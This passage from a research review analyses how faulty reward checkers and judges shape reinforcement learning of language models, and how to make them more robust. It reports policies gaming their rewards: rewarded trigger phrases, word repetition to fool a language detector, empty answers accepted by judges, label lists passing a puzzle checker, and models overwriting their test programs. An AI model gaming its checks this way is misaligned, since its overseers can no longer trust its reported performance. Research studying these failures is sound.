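| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
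| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

"To the result" appears in sound working, as in "add 740.756 to the result". Rewarding it did no direct harm, but once every answer contained it, every answer passed and learning stopped. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and rewarding it taught the policy to repeat those instructions and never give an answer.

The result for "let me verify" is more surprising, since any answer containing it earned the full reward. The phrase's rarity probably explains the result. A phrase in 5.9% of answers appears in at most about 22% of groups of four, compared with 42% for a phrase in 12.8%. Correct answers, which mostly lack the rare phrase, can become common before the phrase does, and then the phrase brings no extra reward.

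Frequency isn't a dependable safeguard, though. The pattern was less consistent for single words, and Egashira and colleagues report that complete collapse is possible even when the initial false positive rate is very low.

A developer can estimate both quantities without training anything. Egashira and colleagues did so from 9,216 answers by the untrained model. But the calculation requires correct labels for those answers and a guess at what the trigger is.

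### Why false negatives mostly delay learning

A policy can also learn to avoid a systematic false negative. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the policies stopped using the format and finished within a point of the clean result. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, so its false negative rate started near 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but repeated words until the language detector misclassified the text. Both then learned the task, though later.

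If the checker rejects every correct answer in some subject, the policy gets no training signal in that subject, and its accuracy there plateaus.

### The same error with another policy

Most of these results also held for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and with two other training algorithms. The results were different when training started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. This model never wrote "python", so the trigger that had ruined the other two policies had no effect. But the tolerance, which had previously caused only a plateau, made accuracy collapse at every setting except the smallest, one part in 10,000. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them taught it nothing useful.

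Xin's audit found a checker in real use with that smallest tolerance. Even there, accuracy levelled off in this experiment.

How hard the trigger is to produce also matters. When the checker accepted answers whose length fell within a certain range, the policies rarely learned to hit the range reliably. The false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3, and training was slower but otherwise close to normal.

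### What an occasional oracle repairs

More training can't fix a plateau if the faulty checker passes every answer. Egashira and colleagues therefore replaced that checker with the exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact checker at one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. With the "python" trigger, accuracy still collapsed at that rate, though a little more slowly, and they had to use the exact checker at every second step to prevent the collapse.

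In most cases the trigger remained, and the faulty checker's FPR still rose to 1, because the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct working. Since every answer then passed the faulty checker, its steps gave no training signal, and all further progress came from the exact checker's steps. The repair is still useful if a developer can use an exact checker for a tenth of the run.

### Which answer judges did policies exploit?

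Planted words are a simplified version of the problem. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems to see what happens with supervisors that developers actually use. In some runs, a small language model reviewed the answers that a rule-based checker rejected, as in TinyV.

On a fixed set of answers, the rules rejected more of the correct ones when stronger models had written them. The researchers tested the language-model judges only on answers the rules had rejected. They fine-tuned one of the judges, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts.

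| Reviewer of rejected answers | Precision | Recall | Policy's best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, as released | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% |

Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate by both measures but worse for training the policy. The policy's reward surged after about 450 steps. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators, score the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Accuracy as scored by GPT-4o dropped steeply towards the end. The policy had learned to produce the kind of empty or meaningless answers that judge models can be led to accept.

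The damage was larger on other data. On a second mathematics collection, the policy scored 55.5% when trained with the fine-tuned judge, compared with 58.7% when trained with the rules alone. On general science, the policy trained with the judge scored 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before any training.

When the researchers tested the unmodified judge directly, they found similar weaknesses, but the policy never exploited them. They suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to find them. If so, a judge that goes unexploited in one training run may still be exploited by a stronger policy.

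One model Huang and colleagues tested, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing an analysis. It resisted nearly all the direct tests, and in training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They recommend judges of this kind, partly because a misleading answer can influence a judge's written reasoning.

The evidence for this trade-off is weak, though it would be an awkward one, since judges that write an analysis have been the best at finding faulty steps. xVerify-3B also has twice as many parameters as the judge that failed, and different training data. A different verifier, which does write an analysis, raised accuracy on the second mathematics collection from 58.7% to 60.6% with no sign of exploitation.

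### A checker that tests only the labels

Deterministic checkers can also have exploitable gaps. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from examples. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the submitted rule to the puzzle's trains and compares the predicted directions with the correct ones.

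A list of answers such as "train 0 goes east" also predicts every direction correctly, so it passes without containing any rule. Checking the wording wouldn't solve this, because a valid rule can take many forms. Some models even wrote the list in the form of a rule that referred to particular cars by name.

The stricter check renames all the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other properties, and tests the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is named train 0 anymore.

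Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with each check. With the weaker check, reward and true performance rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while true performance levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check, reward and true performance stayed together throughout.

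This is strong evidence about the cause, even with only one run per check, because nothing else differed between the runs. The remedy takes little compute, since it only requires rerunning the checker on renamed data, but the developer has to know which details should not affect the correct answer.

Helff and colleagues' survey of released models is harder to interpret. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano submitted 368 answers that passed the weaker check and failed the stricter one, GPT-5 submitted 4, and several models without RLVR training submitted none. Helff and colleagues conclude that RLVR causes the behaviour. But they had to presume that OpenAI used RLVR, because it hasn't published how it trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models with RLVR training also submitted no such answers. Comparing two Olmo versions gives better evidence. Olmo 3 32B submitted none, while version 3.1,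 which had more RLVR training, submitted 13.

Shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort. GPT-5 mini used none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The share of puzzles it really solved rose as well, from 55% to 80%. Most of the shortcuts were on the harder puzzles, where finding a rule takes more work.

### A step judge as the whole reward

DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for reasoning because of reward hacking, and *VeriGate* shows what can happen when one is used. Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems with a 7-billion-parameter PRM. In one version, the product of the PRM's step scores replaced the answer checker's reward. In others, the PRM provided the reward only when all eight sampled answers to a problem were wrong, and the answer checker provided it otherwise. They call this condition a gate.

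They also used the PRM's scores in the update in two ways, giving either each solution one combined score or each step its own advantage, much as in the process version of GRPO. Their proposed method, VeriGate, combines the gate with separate step advantages.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| PRM only, one score per solution | 31.2% | 14.2% | 10.0% |
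| PRM only, separate step advantages | 67.7% | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Gate, one score per solution | 71.0% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Gate, separate step advantages (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the gate. It raised the average by 16.7 points when each solution had one score and by 6.1 when each step had its own advantage. With the gate in place, giving each step its own advantage added only 1.1 points.

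The gate works, probably because it prevents the PRM from ranking a wrong answer above a correct one. The PRM compares answers only in groups where all of them are wrong, and GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from those groups. Such groups are not rare, since the policy failed all eight attempts on 45.6% of the MATH problems before training.

ReCode ignores the judge's score when a program fails. The gate, by contrast, uses only the PRM's score to guide the update when every answer in a group is wrong. This is riskier because PRMs can reward style over logic.

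Agrawal and colleagues tested for such exploitation by training policies on hard problems and scoring their outputs with a second PRM not used in training. The policy trained on the PRM's combined score averaged 0.51 from its own PRM and 0.03 from the second. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so it had learned less that was specific to one PRM. But it was no more accurate on these problems, with about 1.6% of its answers correct, compared with 1.7% for the other policy.

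*VeriGate* reports an improvement of "about 20%" over answer rewards for this model, which is an average of relative gains. The absolute gain is 3.0 points, and about two-thirds of that comes from AMC, a single set of competition problems. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain was 1.6 points.

Using the PRM alone lowered that larger policy's score by only about one point, so replacing the checker doesn't always cause collapse. The larger model may have lost less because it was more capable, or because the training method adjusted only a small set of added weights.

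### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

Testing a supervisor on a fixed set of answers measures its error rate on those answers, but training depends on its error rate on the answers the policy learns to write. Two hypothetical checkers, both of which accept every correct answer, show how much these rates can differ. Checker P also accepts any wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, which initially appears in 1% of wrong answers. Checker Q accepts 20% of wrong answers at random.

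Before training, P looks much better, with a J of 0.99 against 0.80 for Q. On a question that the policy always gets wrong, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of including at least one with the phrase. If exactly one answer contains it, that answer gets a large positive advantage, like a chance match with a random label. The update then makes the phrase more likely, and no correct answer competes with it. P's FPR can climb from 1% towards 100%, while Q's stays at 20% because its false positives share nothing that the policy could learn.

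Supervisors can also get worse without being exploited, because the answers get harder to judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the false positive rate of a verifier without reference answers rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers got stronger. The verifier rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but under 1% of those to the easiest quarter. The study did not involve training, and Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that checkers with reference answers decline in the same way.

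High accuracy may also bring little improvement in training. xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify on a fixed test, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Low accuracy is still a useful warning, because the two least accurate judges in Yan and colleagues' comparison left the policy worse than before training.

Some defects in a checker can be found before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* the checker, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to see which wrong ones it accepts. Fuzzing might reveal, for example, that a code checker treats printed output as proof that a program works. Unlike an accuracy score, fuzzing tests for loopholes directly. It can still miss a loophole that the policy finds later, because a training run tries millions of answers and reinforces whichever ones pass.

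### Does structure matter more than rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that an error's structure determines the kind of training outcome, and its rate determines how severe the harm is within that kind. Random errors mostly slow learning. When the policy can't trigger the errors, they gradually lower accuracy or do limited harm. Training plateaus or collapses when the policy can trigger false positives.

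This explains why policies tolerated random flips on 40% of questions but not errors tied to a word that few answers contained at first. It also fits Chuyifei Zhang's results with incomplete test suites. The suites kept accepting the same kinds of wrong program, but the policy did not learn to write more of them.

The conclusion that exploitable errors are the harmful ones is partly circular, though. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it. With real supervisors, researchers usually don't know whether it can until after training, so the conclusion comes close to saying that harmful errors do harm. Conditional advantage and initial frequency avoid this problem because they are measured on the untrained model, but so far the evidence for them is from decimal sums.

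The rate and structure of errors also can't be completely separated. Egashira and colleagues kept the trigger for the "python" rule the same but varied how often it got wrong answers accepted. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the rule and learned almost normally. A developer who can't remove a loophole may therefore still gain a lot by making it unreliable.

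The narrow range of models and tasks in the reviewed studies is another reason for caution. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Several important results came from a single run or a single pair of policy and judge. Contamination may have inflated some of the Qwen mathematics results.

The choice of model matters because models differ in how readily they find a loophole. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model could overwrite the program that tested its code. Six models first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which showed this kind of cheating. Two Qwen models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

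Evidence from Qwen might therefore overstate the risk for some model families. It could also understate the risk for models much larger than 32 billion parameters, which can find loopholes that small models never reach. Defences have been tested even less. Only seven of the studies tried one against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

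## Can a supervisor be weaker than the model it supervises?

Anyone training the strongest available model has no stronger model to supervise it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that human evaluators may also need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach expert difficulty. A weaker supervisor can still work if checking an answer is easier than finding it.

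*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factoring as an example. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a search, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, so a calculator can check the answer from a policy of any size.

A competition problem whose answer is 204 is different, because nothing about the number shows that it is right. Zhou and colleagues found that language models without a reference answer tended to solve such problems again and compare the results. On hard problems, the models' own solutions were often wrong, and 39.1% of their rejections of correct answers involved such a mistake. A verifier that checks an answer by solving the problem again loses most of the advantage of checking over solving.

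### Problem difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and language-based reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open ones with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model then judged answers from all 15, writing an analysis before its verdict. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models got it right.

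Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier questions, but their ability to reject wrong answers did not change consistently with difficulty.

The strength of the model writing the answers mainly affected how often the supervisor rejected wrong ones. In mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite this rise in false positives. Even if the Qwen2.5 model had accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its Youden's J on that model's answers would have been only 0.17.

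A strong model's mistakes are harder to spot than a weak model's. Weak models contradict themselves or get basic arithmetic wrong, which a reader can notice without solving the problem. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. When another language model sorted the wrong answers by type of error, the share with contradictions or basic errors fell as the generator got stronger.

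Part of the drop from 68% to 17% may be due to model family rather than the generator's strength. The verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that verification works particularly well when the two models come from different families. But nearly all 15 verifiers had more trouble with stronger generators.

Stronger verifiers judged more accurately on average, but the gain depended on how hard the problems were. On medium problems, judging accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, which the models got right 10% to 30% of the time, the average of the rates at which verifiers accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at about 0.65 (a J of 0.30) as verifiers got stronger.

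These patterns also hold for selection. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points less accurate after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. This case is favourable, as filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of such gaps over whole datasets. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Qwen model did about as well with strong generators and on the easiest and hardest problems, but only because neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about ten points in those cases.

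Several weak verifiers combined might succeed where a single one fails. Weaver, a framework that Saad-Falcon and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines weak verifiers to approach the performance of a strong one. This depends on the verifiers making different mistakes, but language-model judges often make the same ones. In Iyengar's tests, the combined score helped on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

### The policy's own majority vote

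A policy can also supervise itself. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains models on test questions without using the answers. For each question, the policy writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the solutions. The updated policy then produces new labels in the same way, so the labels can improve as the policy does.

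Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, though it lost 1.4 points on graduate-level science questions. It may have seen the math problems before, but Llama-3.1-8B also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%. A model can also become more accurate than the majority vote that supplied its first training labels. On AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training.

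On AIME 2024, the majority vote initially gave the right label for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose a policy writes twelve solutions to a problem whose answer is 204. One ends in 204, two end in 180, and the other nine end in nine different wrong numbers. The label is 180, so the two solutions that match it wrongly earn 1 and the correct one wrongly earns 0. The other nine correctly earn 0, so nine of the twelve rewards are right. The untrained model's mistakes were similarly scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

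Zuo and colleagues use this to explain why training works despite poor labels, but the 92% is only about five percentage points better than rejecting every solution. The untrained model was right about 13% of the time, so a supervisor that rejected everything would have given the right reward about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the example, the two solutions ending in 180 get an advantage of +2.24, while the other ten, including the correct one, get −0.45. J for that question is −0.18. Most of the useful signal probably comes from questions where the vote is right.

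That fits how the gains varied with difficulty. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

### Why majority-vote training collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a group that includes some of TTRL's creators, analysed what happens when such training continues. Let $m$ be the share of the policy's solutions that end in the majority answer, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current policy. If each round of training reached its optimum, the share would change according to

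$$\frac{m_{\text{next}}}{1-m_{\text{next}}}=\frac{m}{1-m}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% would go to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. A real update moves only part of the way, but each round starts from the policy the last one produced, so the odds keep multiplying. He et al. prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if that answer never changes and every update raises its share. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

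The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote worked as well as rewarding answers that matched the true ones. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy on test problems fell. The researchers tried five rewards based on the model's agreement with itself or its confidence, and varied four training settings. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. The type of failure depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short solutions, because every extra token lowers that probability, while rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition.

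Over 600 training steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the policy only locally. After training on 32 problems, the policy had drifted about half as far from the original as after training on 512. This helps explain why TTRL worked on AIME and AMC, which are tiny, but the number of problems can't be the whole explanation, because TTRL also worked on MATH-500, which has 500 problems.

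In an extreme test, the policy was trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly every majority vote on them was wrong. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. With so few correct labels, a rising score is weak evidence that the policy learned any mathematics from the votes, as with the random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*.

Average accuracy can also hide losses. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows individual problems through majority-vote training. Gupta and Joshi report that, across three models, the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen when a policy starts solving every time a problem it used to solve in six attempts out of ten, but stops solving one it used to solve in two out of ten. The proposed remedy,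 TTRL-Guard, doesn't need the true answers, because it tracks only how dominant each problem's leading answer is and how often the label has recently changed.

### Asking the policy to check its work

A policy can also judge its solutions one by one instead of counting votes. He et al. tested this on Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, such as making 36 from 3, 5 and 7. Finding (5 + 7) × 3 takes some trial and error, but checking it takes only two operations. The policy wrote an expression, answered a second prompt about whether the expression was correct, and received its own verdict as the reward.

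This worked better than rewarding confidence. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit its own judgments and the accuracy of the rewards dropped, but that accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of puzzles the policy actually solved kept rising. The wording of the second prompt mattered a great deal. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and rose from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

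Countdown is close to the best case for self-checking, because a complete test needs only arithmetic. Mathematical proofs are a harder case, because the verifier may share the misunderstanding that caused a gap in the proof. The puzzle results from He and colleagues therefore can't show whether a policy will detect gaps in its own proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2, from late 2025, also uses self-verification results as rewards in reinforcement learning, although He and colleagues note that its implementation differs from theirs.

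### Requiring a proof of the majority answer

Another option is to keep the vote and add a check from outside the policy. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the proof checker Lean. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and a separate system translates only the most common answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, solutions with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Checking only one answer per problem reduces the computation needed.

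When a proof fails, Chen and colleagues take the reward away from the majority answer and compare the remaining answers by popularity. A failed proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong, and giving every solution 0 would give GRPO no training signal.

Suppose four of the eight solutions end in A, three in B and one in C, and the proof of A fails. Their formula gives the A solutions −0.0025 each, the B solutions +0.086 each and the C solution −0.248. GRPO turns these into advantages of about −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. The update therefore hardly penalises A, the majority answer. It mostly encourages B and discourages C, even though C could be correct.

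Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. These are average scores over nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, code and general tasks:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
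| Proof check; all get 0 if it fails | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof check; majority still rewarded if it fails | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof check; other answers compared if it fails (JURY-RL) | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL performed as well as training on true answers, without using any. Its Lean system, the translation pipeline mentioned earlier, had a precision of 84.5% and, on the training problems, a recall of 88.0%. The language-model judge had a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 96.1%. Lean itself checks a strong policy's proof as reliably as a weak one's.

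By Chen and colleagues' formula, rewarding the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds is the same as a plain majority vote, yet in the table it scored 7 points lower on the largest model. They attribute this to reinforcing unproved answers, but a plain vote reinforces the same answers. The difference more likely comes from variation between runs or an unreported difference in set-up, and either would make the smaller gaps in the table hard to trust. JURY-RL beat the plain vote with all three models, so the proof check probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

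### A tool that is usually wrong when it accepts

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) improved the vote with a much less precise check. For each solution, a small coding model reads the problem and the solution and writes a Python program to compute the answer. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as five votes instead of one. The winning answer becomes the label, as in TTRL.

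The coding model has 1.5 billion parameters and solves only 1.7% of AIME problems on its own. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one of the policies it supervised, solved 7.7% before any training. The weaker supervisor could still help because it had the solution as a hint and used Python for the calculations.

Gupta and Joshi put the precision of this check at 25% to 39%, so most of the solutions it accepted were wrong. Even so, the weighted vote beat plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three test sets. Accepting only confirmed solutions, which turns the weight into a filter, was less reliable and could do worse than TTRL. Two made-up questions with 64 solutions each show why:

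| Question | Answer | Solutions | Accepted by the tool | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 (right) | 12 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 |
| 1 | 180 (wrong) | 16 | 2 | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| 2 | 75 (right) | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 (wrong) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 3 |

On the first question, the tool also accepts ten of the remaining 36 solutions, all with different wrong answers. Only 6 of its 18 acceptances are correct, a precision of 33%. The extra votes still change the label from 180 to 204, because the correct acceptances all support 204 and the wrong ones are spread over many answers.

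On the second question, the tool fails to confirm any correct solution, perhaps because the coding model can't translate the method into Python. The filter discards all 40 correct solutions, so the label comes from the three incorrect solutions that the tool accepted. The weighted vote keeps the 40, and the three accepted solutions don't outweigh them. With weighting, a poor tool can therefore change the result of a close vote but not overturn a large majority.

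The exact weight mattered little, since counting a confirmed solution twice did almost as well as counting it five times. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% with the weighted vote and 15.8% with plain TTRL. AIME has only 30 problems, so this gain amounts to one or two problems, and many of the other gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than any single result. With 16 solutions per problem instead of 64, the weighted vote still reached 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than plain TTRL.

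The benefit was larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Here the supervising model translated each solution into formulas for the solver Z3. Plain TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while the weighted vote raised it to 78.5%.

A supervisor can be too weak to check solutions even by writing programs. When a 0.5-billion-parameter coding model checked a policy of the same size, the results were worse than with plain TTRL on all three mathematics tests. The coding model often copied the solution's answer into a program that only printed it. Such a program confirms any solution, right or wrong, so it adds votes without adding evidence. Other programs didn't run.

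### Buying labels for some of the questions

A developer can also pay for correct labels on problems where the majority vote is likely to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which labels for 20% of the problems kept majority-vote training from collapsing when the researchers chose problems of this kind, but not when they chose at random.

In the figures Gupta and Joshi take from the tool-verification study, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems. By a rough calculation, adding correct labels to a randomly chosen fifth of the problems would fix a fifth of those errors and leave about 21% of all problems with a wrong label, because most of the added labels would go to problems where the vote was already right. Using the same number of labels only on problems where the vote was wrong would leave about 6%.

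Targeting is harder than the calculation implies, because the developer has to identify likely errors without knowing the answers. A split vote is a warning sign, but a policy that consistently makes the same mistake can produce a nearly unanimous vote for a wrong answer. On AIME 2024, where the majority vote was wrong on 73% of problems, even perfect targeting with a 20% budget would leave more than half of the problems mislabelled.
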